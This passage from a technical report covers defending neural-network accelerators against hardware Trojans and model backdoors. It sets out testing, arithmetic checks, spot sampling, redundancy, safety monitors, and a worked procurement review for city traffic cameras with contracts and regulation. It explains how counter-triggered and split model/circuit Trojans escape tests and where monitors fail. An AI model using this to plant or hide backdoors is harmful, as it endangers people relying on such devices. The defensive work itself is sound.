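A camera that runs continuously for ten years processes about 9.5 billion images. The digit accelerator could process that many in 3.6 hours and the CIFAR-10 accelerator in 55 days. If a device runs much faster than its camera, a buyer can test it on as many images as it will ever process in use. A longer counter would not help the attacker, because the Trojan would then never activate during the product's life.

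The software copy would probably be too slow to match the device's speed, so the tester can store the correct logits for a small set of images beforehand and run those images repeatedly. Every output needs checking because a periodic Trojan might change the output for only one image in four billion before its counter restarts.

The device also has to run for the whole test without a reset. A test bench that restarts the device between batches has the same weakness as FINN's own check. If the power fails on day 20 of a 25-day test, the counter goes back to zero and the tester has to start again.

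Some counters track clock cycles rather than images, so supplying images faster doesn't speed them up. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* gives the example of a 40-bit counter, which takes about 20 minutes to reach its maximum at a billion cycles a second. A 48-bit counter at 100 million cycles a second would take 33 days.

*Bomberman*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, describes counters that are even harder for a test to run to the end. Some advance only on irregular events, such as an interrupt, which repeating the same thousand images might never cause. Others spread the count over registers in different parts of the chip. A reviewer with the source code would do better to look for the counter itself. Trippel and colleagues' tool simulates the design and searches for stored values that never repeat and never run through their full range. It found all six kinds of counter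 they had planted in four designs, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%, although none of the designs was a neural-network accelerator.

Resets make testing harder, but they can protect a device in service. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* proposes cutting the power to a circuit before it has run for longer than it did in testing, so that no counter gets further in service than it did in the tests. Suppose a car restarts its accelerator at least every ten hours. At thirty frames a second, the accelerator processes at most 1.08 million images between restarts. The CIFAR-10 accelerator could process that many in a nine-minute test, but testing for a counter of clock cycles would take the full ten hours. A counter stored in memory that keeps its contents without power would defeat this defence, but it is difficult to add such memory to an ordinary chip without the other designers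 noticing.

### Checking the arithmetic without repeating it

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check a matrix product in 1977. Suppose the device multiplies the matrices A and B and returns C. The checker picks a random list of numbers, s, computes Bs and then A(Bs), and compares the result with Cs.

The two always match if C is correct. If C is wrong, at least one entry of C − AB is not zero. For any choice of the other numbers in s, at most one value of the number that multiplies this entry makes the two match. The check therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values the checker chooses from. After k independent rounds, the bound is 1/|S|ᵏ.

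Multiplying two 512 by 512 matrices in the ordinary way takes 512³ = 134,217,728 multiplications. One round of the check takes 3 × 512² = 786,432, about 171 times fewer. If the checker chooses from 256 values, three rounds take about 2.4 million multiplications and have at most a 1 in 16.8 million chance of accepting a wrong product.

Embedded devices often process one image at a time, so a fully connected layer multiplies its weights by a single list of inputs. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that the plain check saves no work in this case, because combining the weights takes as much work as computing the layer. Because the weights stay the same from image to image, Tramèr and Boneh combine them once in advance.

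In the three-class layer, the checker might choose the numbers 2, 3 and 1 for "stop", "right of way" and "speed limit". Adding the trusted weights in those proportions gives 75, 165 and 75. For a plain stop sign, with inputs of 12, 4 and 1, the expected result is

75 × 12 + 165 × 4 + 75 × 1 = 1,635.

Before biases are added, a clean device's totals are 550, 135 and 130, and their weighted sum, 2 × 550 + 3 × 135 + 130, is also 1,635. If a Trojan replaces the weight of 15 with 127, the middle total becomes 247 and the weighted sum becomes 1,971, so the check fails even though the image has no yellow square and the label is correct.

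The accelerator must not have access to the checker's numbers when it computes its answer. Otherwise, it could choose errors that cancel in the check, such as adding 2,000 to "right of way" and subtracting 3,000 from "stop". In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the device's claimed product is therefore fixed before the random numbers are drawn. Tramèr and Boneh keep the numbers secret and reuse them, but Merbaum and colleagues warn that such secrets leak over many queries. A remote server might exploit the leak, but a small Trojan sealed inside a chip probably could not, because it would need extra circuitry to work out the numbers.

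Tramèr and Boneh had a protected area of an Intel processor check the work of an untrusted GPU. Depending on the network, this was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the protected area. For VGG-16, the prepared values took 36 megabytes, compared with 550 for the weights. The method moved more than 50 megabytes between the two processors for each image, so a car's camera would require at least 1.5 gigabytes a second.

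### What the device has to reveal

Freivalds' check requires trusted weights and the inputs and outputs of every layer it covers. An accelerator generated by FINN passes intermediate results directly from one layer to the next inside the chip, so an outside checker can't see them. Xilinx's accelerator is more promising because it writes them to shared memory, but only after rounding and limiting them to 8 bits. The check applies to the full totals, so the accelerator would need to output those too.

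With that access, the check would catch any Trojan as soon as it changed a covered total, including one that swaps weights or alters logits. It would not catch a backdoor in the trusted weights, such as one added by a malicious quantizer, because the accelerator would be multiplying correctly. The check also doesn't cover the steps between the matrix products, but the processor can do those itself. In VGG-16 they take only about 1.5% of the computing time on a single processor thread.

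### Checking a sample in service

Even if a device hides its intermediate results, a trusted processor can recompute some of its final outputs to check them. If the processor checks a random 1% of inferences, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 300 wrong outputs.

| Share checked | Average gap between checks at 30 frames a second | Wrong outputs needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
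|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 seconds | 2,995 |
| 1% | 3.3 seconds | 299 |
| 10% | 0.33 seconds | 29 |

These checks use the images the device processes in service, which can include the attacker's trigger even if nobody knows what it looks like. Laboratory comparisons usually have no triggered images. If the processor saves every image that causes a disagreement, an investigator can examine those images and may find the trigger patch.

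The processor has to choose the images at random. If it checked frames 1, 101, 201 and so on, it would never catch a Trojan that acted only on frames 5, 105, 205 and so on. A Trojan that gave one wrong answer in every hundred images would produce 300 wrong answers in about 17 minutes, any of which a random check could catch.

Sampling may detect a rare attack too late. Suppose a car has a stop sign in view for three seconds, or 90 frames, and the backdoor makes the network misclassify the sign in 70 of them. Checking 1% of frames gives about a 50% chance of detecting the attack, possibly after the car has driven through the junction. Sampling works better across a fleet whose cars report disagreements to the manufacturer, because the 300 wrong outputs can come from any of them and one discovery can protect the rest. A Trojan programmed for a single car and used once would probably escape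 detection.

Comparing outputs in this way would not reveal a Trojan that only leaks data, or a backdoor that is also in the software copy.

### Moving the weights and hiding the inputs

The owner can also try to stop a Trojan without finding it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest reordering the weights sent to the accelerator, because their Trojan finds its targets by address. The owner can do this without changing the function the network computes by reordering the neurons in one layer and making the matching change in the next.

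Reordering might reveal the Trojan by accident, although they say it prevents the attack but cannot detect the Trojan. Suppose the owner reverses the order of the three inputs in the small layer, so the "right of way" weights become 15, 60 and −10. The Trojan still writes 127 to the third position, which now belongs to the strongest input on a plain stop sign. The "right of way" total rises from 215 to 1,859, above the 530 for "stop", and the network misreads every such sign. In a layer of 44,000 weights the effect would be much smaller, but the Trojan would no longer be replacing weights chosen to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so comparing the device with the software copy would be more likely to reveal the replacements.

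The new order has to be secret, and preferably different in every car, because an attacker who extracts the reordered model can reprogram the Trojan. Reordering can also move the neurons that HAMLOCK's circuit monitors, although Amgain and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the compiler can move them back to the infected part of the chip. Reordering doesn't affect a counter that forces one output unless the owner also reorders the classes, and even then the counter still produces wrong answers, but for a different class.

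Hiding the inputs works against circuits triggered by a pattern in the data. Tramèr and Boneh add random numbers r to a layer's inputs x before the untrusted chip receives them. The chip computes (x + r)W, where W is the layer's weights, and the trusted processor subtracts rW to recover xW. The chip never receives the real image or the real intermediate values. But the processor has to prepare a new r and rW for every use, and computing rW takes as much work as the layer itself, so the method suits a device that is idle most of the time better than a car's camera. It would not stop a Trojan triggered by a counter or a backdoor in the weights.

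### A second accelerator

Another option, which doesn't require knowing the trigger beforehand, is to run the model on two accelerators from different suppliers and compare their answers. HAMLOCK's altered model almost never gives the attacker's answer without the malicious hardware, so when the patch appeared, the answers from an infected chip and a clean one would nearly always differ. With only two chips, a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, but the device can signal for help or do something cautious. A third chip would allow a majority vote.

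The main practical problem is that the two versions of the model can disagree even without a Trojan, because two suppliers' tools will probably quantize it differently. If they disagreed on 3% of frames, a camera would produce nearly one false alarm a second. A car could ignore disagreements that last only a frame or two, but it would then also miss a Trojan that acted on every fifth image.

*Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* gives the usual argument for combining defences: if two independent systems each detect an attack 90% of the time, at least one of them will detect it 99% of the time. Two brands of accelerator are not necessarily independent. They may contain the same licensed core, and both would correctly run the same backdoored model. A second chip also requires money, space and power, which are scarce in the products that use embedded accelerators. Using it only for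 a random sample of images would save power but bring back the delays of spot checks.

### Limiting the harm of a wrong answer

A safety monitor is a simple, separate program or circuit that blocks dangerous actions whatever the network outputs. A car could slow down when its map shows a stop sign that the camera system reads as right of way. Radar could check the distance to the car in front, which would limit the harm from an attack like ShrinkBox. A door could require a badge as well as a recognised face.

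A monitor is the only measure here that can reduce the harm from a backdoor anywhere in the system, including one in the original weights. It works only if it does not get its information from the accelerator it checks. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* uses on-chip monitors as its last line of defence and argues that the worst remaining attack is then denial of service, in which the device stops working.

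A monitor can check an ordinary circuit's output against a specification, but this works less well for a neural network because there is no simple rule for deciding what a photograph shows. Cross-checking with other sources does not always help, since a map will not include a temporary stop sign at roadworks and a radar cannot read a speed limit. The monitor will miss wrong answers that look reasonable, as well as a Trojan that leaks the network's weights. Denial of service can be serious too, since an attacker who knew the monitor's rules could use a sticker to make every infected car on a motorway brake.

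## How should a buyer organise the supply-chain review?

Few buyers can afford every check, so a review should start with the harm a wrong output could do, then identify the suppliers who could cause that output. Suppose a city is buying 400 cameras for its road junctions at €4,000 each. (The city and all its prices are invented.) Each camera sends a signal to the traffic lights when someone is still on a crossing, so that cars wait longer, and when an ambulance is coming, so that it gets a green light.

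The main contractor, or integrator, downloaded a trained network from a public model library and retrained it on pictures of the city's streets. It then used an open-source generator similar to FINN to turn the network into an 8-bit accelerator on an FPGA, with the weights in a separate file. The circuit includes an encrypted IP core that sharpens the camera's picture. An overseas board maker assembles the cameras, loads the files and runs the update server.

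### What could go wrong at a junction?

The worst outcome is that a camera misses a pedestrian and the signals let the traffic go. An attacker may find it more useful to make the cameras mistake a van with the right sticker for an ambulance, since the van would then get a green light at every junction. A Trojan triggered by a counter could also make all 400 cameras fail on the same morning, and one that leaks data could send out pictures of passers-by.

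The city can limit some of this harm before it inspects anything. Signal controllers normally include a separate circuit that prevents two conflicting greens, so a camera can't cause those. The city should also let the camera lengthen the walking time but never shorten it below a fixed minimum. On a 14-metre crossing, a minimum based on a walking speed of one metre a second is 14 seconds. Somebody who walks at 0.7 metres a second needs 20 seconds, so if the camera missed them, they would still be 4.2 metres from the kerb when the time ran out. Near a hospital, a fixed 20 seconds would protect that person too, but would lengthen queues. Before giving an ambulance priority, the controller can require a radio signal from the vehicle as well as detection by the camera.

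### Who controls both the hardware and the toolchain?

| Supplier | What it controls | What it knows about the final network |
|---|---|---|
| Model publisher | Original weights | Nothing about the retraining |
| Integrator | Retraining, conversion, bitstream | Everything |
| Generator project | The tool that writes the circuit | Nothing, though each copy of the tool processes the whole network |
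| Core vendor | The encrypted picture core | Nothing |
| FPGA maker and its foundry | The chip and its design software | Nothing, though the software processes the whole circuit |
| Board maker | Parts, wiring, loaded files, update server | Every file it loads, unless somebody has encrypted it |

A Trojan like HAMLOCK needs matching changes in the model and the circuit, so the reviewer looks for anyone who can make both. The integrator can, because it retrains the network, runs the generator and produces the bitstream. The board maker assembles the parts and also runs the update server. If it holds the key that signs updates, it can replace the bitstream and the weights together.

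The city can easily address the risk from the board maker by keeping the signing key itself. The risk from the integrator is harder to address, so the city pays an outside laboratory to repeat the conversion with a copy of the generator obtained directly from the project. The city could instead have another firm train the network, but that firm would have to start from the public download, because HAMLOCK's one-neuron signal survived ordinary fine-tuning.

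Suppliers with different names may also have the same owner. If one group owned both the core vendor and the board maker, the table would understate what that group could do. In July, NIST (2026) finished a quick-start guide to investigating suppliers, and a city can do this kind of check without engineers.

### Which check finds which Trojan?

In the table, "likely" means that the check should find the Trojan even if the reviewer doesn't know the trigger, and "blind" means that the check will almost certainly miss the Trojan. The other entries state the condition the check depends on. Nobody has tried most of these combinations of check and Trojan, so the entries are mainly inferences from what each Trojan alters.

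| Trojan | Signatures and hashes | Model scan | Rebuild with a clean tool | Reading the design files | Device against software copy | Random checks in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the downloaded weights | Blind | If the trigger is small and consistent | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind |
| Backdoor that quantization activates | Blind | If run on the converted model | Blind | Blind | Blind | If compared with the unquantized model |
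| Backdoor from a tampered compiler or quantizer | If somebody altered the tool after signing | If the converted file is readable | Likely | Blind | If ordinary totals change | If a triggered frame comes up |
| Counter added by the accelerator generator | If somebody altered the tool after signing | Blind | Likely | Likely | If the test outlasts the counter | Likely, once it has started |
| Signal in the model, payload in the circuit | Blind | Blind | If the payload is not in the source | If the whole design is readable | Blind | If a triggered frame comes up |
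| Programmable circuit in an IP core | Blind | Blind | Blind | If the core is readable | If already programmed | If already programmed |
| Files replaced by the board maker or updater | If the city holds the key | If run on files from the device | If compared with files from the device | If run on files from the device | If ordinary totals change | If a triggered frame comes up |
| Cells added to the FPGA by its foundry | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | If ordinary totals change | If a triggered frame comes up |

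A backdoor in the downloaded weights is the hardest for this city to find, because only the scan might detect it. The city could also run some frames through a second network from an unrelated publisher and compare the outputs, but someone would have to review all the disagreements that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

The table omits photographing the chip. This would be the best check for the last row, but the city couldn't use it to check the bitstream, which exists only as settings in the finished FPGA.

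### Choosing checks by cost and consequence

The city sets aside €80,000, or 5% of the purchase price, and spends €76,000 of it.

| Check | Cost | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the signal controller | €5,000 | Missed pedestrians and false ambulances, whatever their cause |
| Scans of the downloaded and converted models | €6,000 | Model publisher and integrator |
| Independent rebuild and reading of the generated code | €25,000 | Generator and integrator |
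| Long comparison on three cameras | €8,000 | Counters |
| Reading the files back from all 400 cameras | €12,000 | Board maker |
| Random checks for five years | €20,000 | Triggers that nobody has guessed |

The laboratory also offers to photograph one FPGA for €150,000, nearly twice the whole budget. The city declines. The FPGA's maker sells the same chip to thousands of customers and doesn't know what circuit any of them will load, so a Trojan in the silicon would be a clumsy way to attack one city's junctions.

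With less money, the city could read back only a random sample of the cameras. A sample of 55 of the 400 would cost €1,650 and, if the board maker had altered 20 cameras, would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the board maker had altered only the camera at one chosen junction, the chance would be 14%. The city pays for all 400 because an attacker interested in one junction is at least as plausible as one interested in twenty.

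### What counts as a pass?

The city should write its acceptance criteria before anyone tests a camera. Otherwise, a supplier with a late delivery will argue that whatever the test turned up is harmless. For these cameras, the criteria could be:

1. The laboratory's bitstream matches the delivered one bit for bit, or the integrator explains every difference.
2. The laboratory can account for every counter in the generated code, and for every comparison with a fixed value.
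3. On 300,000 varied street pictures, every logit from the device equals the one from the software copy.
4. Three cameras run for 25 hours at full speed, without a reset and without one mismatch.
5. Each class of road user meets its own accuracy limit, so that good results on cars can't hide bad ones on pedestrians.
6. The bitstream and weights in every installed camera match the approved files.

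Meeting the third criterion shows, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is below one in 100,000. At thirty frames a second, each camera could still produce up to 26 disagreements a day.

The fourth depends on the city cutting each camera's power every night. A camera processes about 2.6 million frames between restarts, compared with 18 million in a 25-hour test at 200 frames a second, so an ordinary counter of frames or clock cycles reaches a higher count in the test than it ever will at a junction. The traffic signals can run on fixed timings during the minute that the restart takes. The laboratory also looks for circuitry that could save a count through a power cut.

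If even one result doesn't match, the buyer should hold the whole batch until someone has traced the cause. It will usually be innocent, such as a rounding rule the integrator forgot to mention.

### What should the contract secure?

Several of these checks need the integrator's cooperation, and the integrator has much more reason to cooperate before the city signs the contract than afterwards.

| Evidence | What the city asks for | Term that secures it |
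|---|---|---|
| Design access | Generated code and netlist, plus an outside laboratory's report on the encrypted core | A named laboratory may read them under a confidentiality agreement, and a third party keeps a copy in case the integrator closes |
| Build records | Tool versions and hashes, settings, calibration pictures, random seed | The integrator keeps them for as long as the cameras are in use and repeats the build on request |
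| Component lists | Software list that includes the model and the generator; hardware list down to the chip factory and test site | A new list with every batch and every update |
| Notice of changes | New tool version, core, factory, subcontractor or owner | 60 days before a planned change, 72 hours after a suspected compromise |
| Retained samples | Two cameras from each batch, chosen by the city | The city seals and stores them |
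| Rights to test | A port that accepts picture files and returns logits; read-back left switched on | The city may open, test and destroy cameras, and may share the results with other buyers |

If the core vendor's licence forbids anyone to study the core, the integrator can't grant full design access to that part of the circuit, even if it has promised to. The integrator therefore has to put the same terms into its own contracts with the core vendor and the board maker, and the city should see those contracts or at least the relevant clauses.

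A sealed camera retained by the buyer can help a later investigation, although it is not a golden reference. If a camera at a junction misbehaves in 2031, an investigator can compare it with the sealed one to find out whether the change was there at delivery or arrived in an update.

A list of parts is more useful than a supplier's general promises. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, notes that a supplier's statement of compliance is useful only at one point in time, because governments keep changing their lists of restricted companies. The city can recheck a list of parts after each change. It should also ask where the board maker bought the FPGAs, because Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have been entering global distribution channels.

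### Controlling updates after delivery

An update that changes the network's layers needs a new bitstream as well as new weights, so the city has to repeat the whole review, including the rebuild, the long comparison and the scans. If the layers stay the same, only the weights file changes, so the laboratory can check that the bitstream is identical to the approved one, scan the new model and rerun the comparison on pictures.

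The integrator signs each update, and the city adds its own signature after the checks. Cameras install only files that have both signatures. Five cameras at quiet junctions run the update for two weeks before the others get it. The city keeps every approved version so that it can roll back, but cameras should refuse any version the city has withdrawn for a security fault.

Firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the board) needs the same two signatures because, as Geller reports, attackers can use it to sabotage a model. The contract can let urgent security fixes skip the two weeks, provided they do not change the bitstream or the weights.

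The random checks start when the cameras go into service. Each camera sends one frame and its logits every ten seconds on average, at moments the control centre picks. The city's cameras together send 40 frames a second, and one server recomputes the logits with the approved model. A camera that keeps failing to send the requested frames should get a visit too.

### Proof of origin and proof of correct behaviour

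Buyers often collect many signatures, component lists and certificates of manufacture because suppliers can produce them cheaply, then treat them as evidence of what the hardware or software does. These records are evidence of where it came from. Evidence of what it does comes from comparing logits, running simulations or constructing formal proofs.

In the city's case, the cameras could contain a backdoor even if every document were genuine. The publisher could have trained the network to ignore pedestrians next to a certain sticker, and the documents would still correctly show that the model came from that publisher, the generator was the official version, the FPGA came from an authorised distributor and the board maker used the right parts. Conversely, the buyer would have to replace a memory chip from a banned manufacturer even if it worked perfectly.

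Evidence of origin is still worth having because it shows whom to suspect, whether the laboratory tested the version the city installed, and which other cameras to recall after a Trojan is found.

### What do the rules require in late 2026?

Most of the main rules deal with origin or with how a supplier manages risk, and none sets a test for Trojans in accelerators.

NIST SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), is a general guide to supply-chain security that covers strategy, policies, plans and risk assessments. NIST corrected it in November 2024, partly to clarify its advice on software component lists. In December 2025, NIST added a fillable questionnaire for planning an assessment. NIST's *C-SCRM Fact Sheet* (2026) still calls the guide the primary technical resource, but says that NIST has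 proposed updates. A city can follow the guide voluntarily. The fact sheet also lists SP 1800-34, which covers ways to verify that a device's internal components are genuine and unaltered, so it is closer to the board maker's part of the problem.

CISA's framework for hardware bills of materials is voluntary. It has separate entries for a chip's supplier, the factory that made it, and the company that packaged and tested it. It leaves out software bills of materials, and it records who provided the firmware but not where it came from. Its entries mostly describe physical parts, so the city should ask the integrator to add the licensed cores inside the FPGA. According to TechTarget, the European Union will require machine-readable software bills of materials from 11 December 2027. The legal definition covers only a product's software elements, so a supplier could comply without naming the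 picture core.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** (European Union, 2024), a law on hardware and software products, would cover the cameras because they connect to a network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then take care that components from other companies do not compromise the product, and must normally deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years. Public buyers must consider compliance when they choose a product. The city may want to use its cameras for twelve years, so it should write the support period it needs into the contract instead of relying on the five-year minimum.

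Under the part of the law that already applies, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A Trojan that nobody has used yet is not an actively exploited vulnerability, although the break-in that planted it might count as a severe incident. The city's own 72-hour clause avoids the question of whether the manufacturer must report such a Trojan. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that manufacturers must still report after support ends but no longer have to handle vulnerabilities, so the owner of an old camera could learn of a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't have to fix.

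**The AI Act.** The European Union's list of high-risk AI uses includes safety components in road traffic management, which probably covers a camera that controls signals. The rules for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. The order date may matter, because Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions a grace period for systems already on the market.

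A high-risk AI product that meets the requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the necessary level of protection. This settles only the legal question, so the laboratory would still have to compare the logits.

**US limits on chip suppliers.** A 2022 law stops federal agencies from buying products that contain certain companies' chips from 23 December 2027. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* names the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC and their affiliates. CXMT and YMTC make memory chips, and the cameras store their weights in a memory chip, so the city should know who made that chip.

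The rule that would implement the ban still appears to be a proposal. Under the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), suppliers would have to make a reasonable inquiry, certify the result and pass the terms on to subcontractors. They would have 72 hours to report a banned chip, although the law allows up to 60 days. Agencies could keep equipment they already have, and commercial products with no alternative source would get another year.

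The rule would bind federal agencies and their contractors, not cities. It could still help this city, because some suppliers would also have to tell their other customers about banned chips. An older law on video surveillance equipment limits American cities more strictly and also restricts how they can spend federal grants. The list of equipment that the Federal Communications Commission refuses to authorise has been growing too. Jeydel's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* describes a series of new rules, so the city should check the list on the day it orders.

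### Smaller, military and automotive buyers

A town that buys ten finished cameras from a catalogue will not get the design files, and the seller may refuse to provide the quantized model. The town can still limit the cameras' control over the signals, cut their power every night, test them on its own footage of each class of road user and ask for component lists. It can also ask whether a larger buyer has reviewed the same version. The scans, the rebuild and the long comparison cost the city €39,000, so twenty towns that bought one version together could have the same work done for €1,950 each. Without design access, the town has almost no protection against a programmable circuit or a split Trojan, so it should not use the cameras where a wrong answer could kill somebody.

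A defence buyer has to assume that an attacker can reach a foundry or a design-software company, so the rows that the city could neglect become important. The buyer can insist on readable source for every core, choose a trusted foundry, photograph sample chips and load the weights in its own building so that the board maker never sees them. It can also give the model and the circuit to separate contractors. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products made exclusively for defence, so the buyer has to write the protections it wants into the contract.

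Cars with European type approval are outside that Act too, but carmakers work under UN Regulation 155, which requires them to show how they manage cyber risks from their suppliers. The bigger difference is scale. Photographing a chip for €150,000 would cost the city €375 per camera, but it would cost a carmaker 15 cents per car over a million cars. Putting a second €20 accelerator in each device, however, would cost the city €8,000 in total and the carmaker €20 million. A carmaker should therefore spend heavily on checks that it does once per design, and look for in-service checks that need no extra parts.

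### The risk that the city accepts

At the end of the review, the city should write down what it has not ruled out. For these cameras, the statement would say:

- **The downloaded network may contain a backdoor.** The scans found none, but they work best on small, consistent triggers. If a trigger made a camera miss a pedestrian, the fixed walking time would still apply, but it would be too short for some slow walkers. The city has set longer fixed times near hospitals and accepts the risk elsewhere.
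- **The official generator or the FPGA's design software may be malicious.** The rebuild used the same programs, so it would not show this. Reading the generated code would probably reveal one from the generator, but not one from the design software.
- **Nobody on the city's side has read the encrypted core.** The city has an outside laboratory's report on it, and tests that would miss a dormant circuit.
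- **The random checks will probably miss a single attack.** They cover one frame in 300. If an attack on the circuit causes 70 wrong frames, the chance of catching it is about 21%, and the city would need to suffer 13 such attacks for a 95% chance of catching one.
- **A camera could leak pictures without changing any answer.** The city's network lets the cameras contact only its own server, which blocks the easy routes but not a hidden radio signal.
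- **The silicon of the FPGA is unexamined.** The city thinks an attack there unlikely and has spent nothing on it.

The head of the transport department signs the statement. The city reopens it after a change of supplier or owner, a new bitstream, or an unexplained mismatch.
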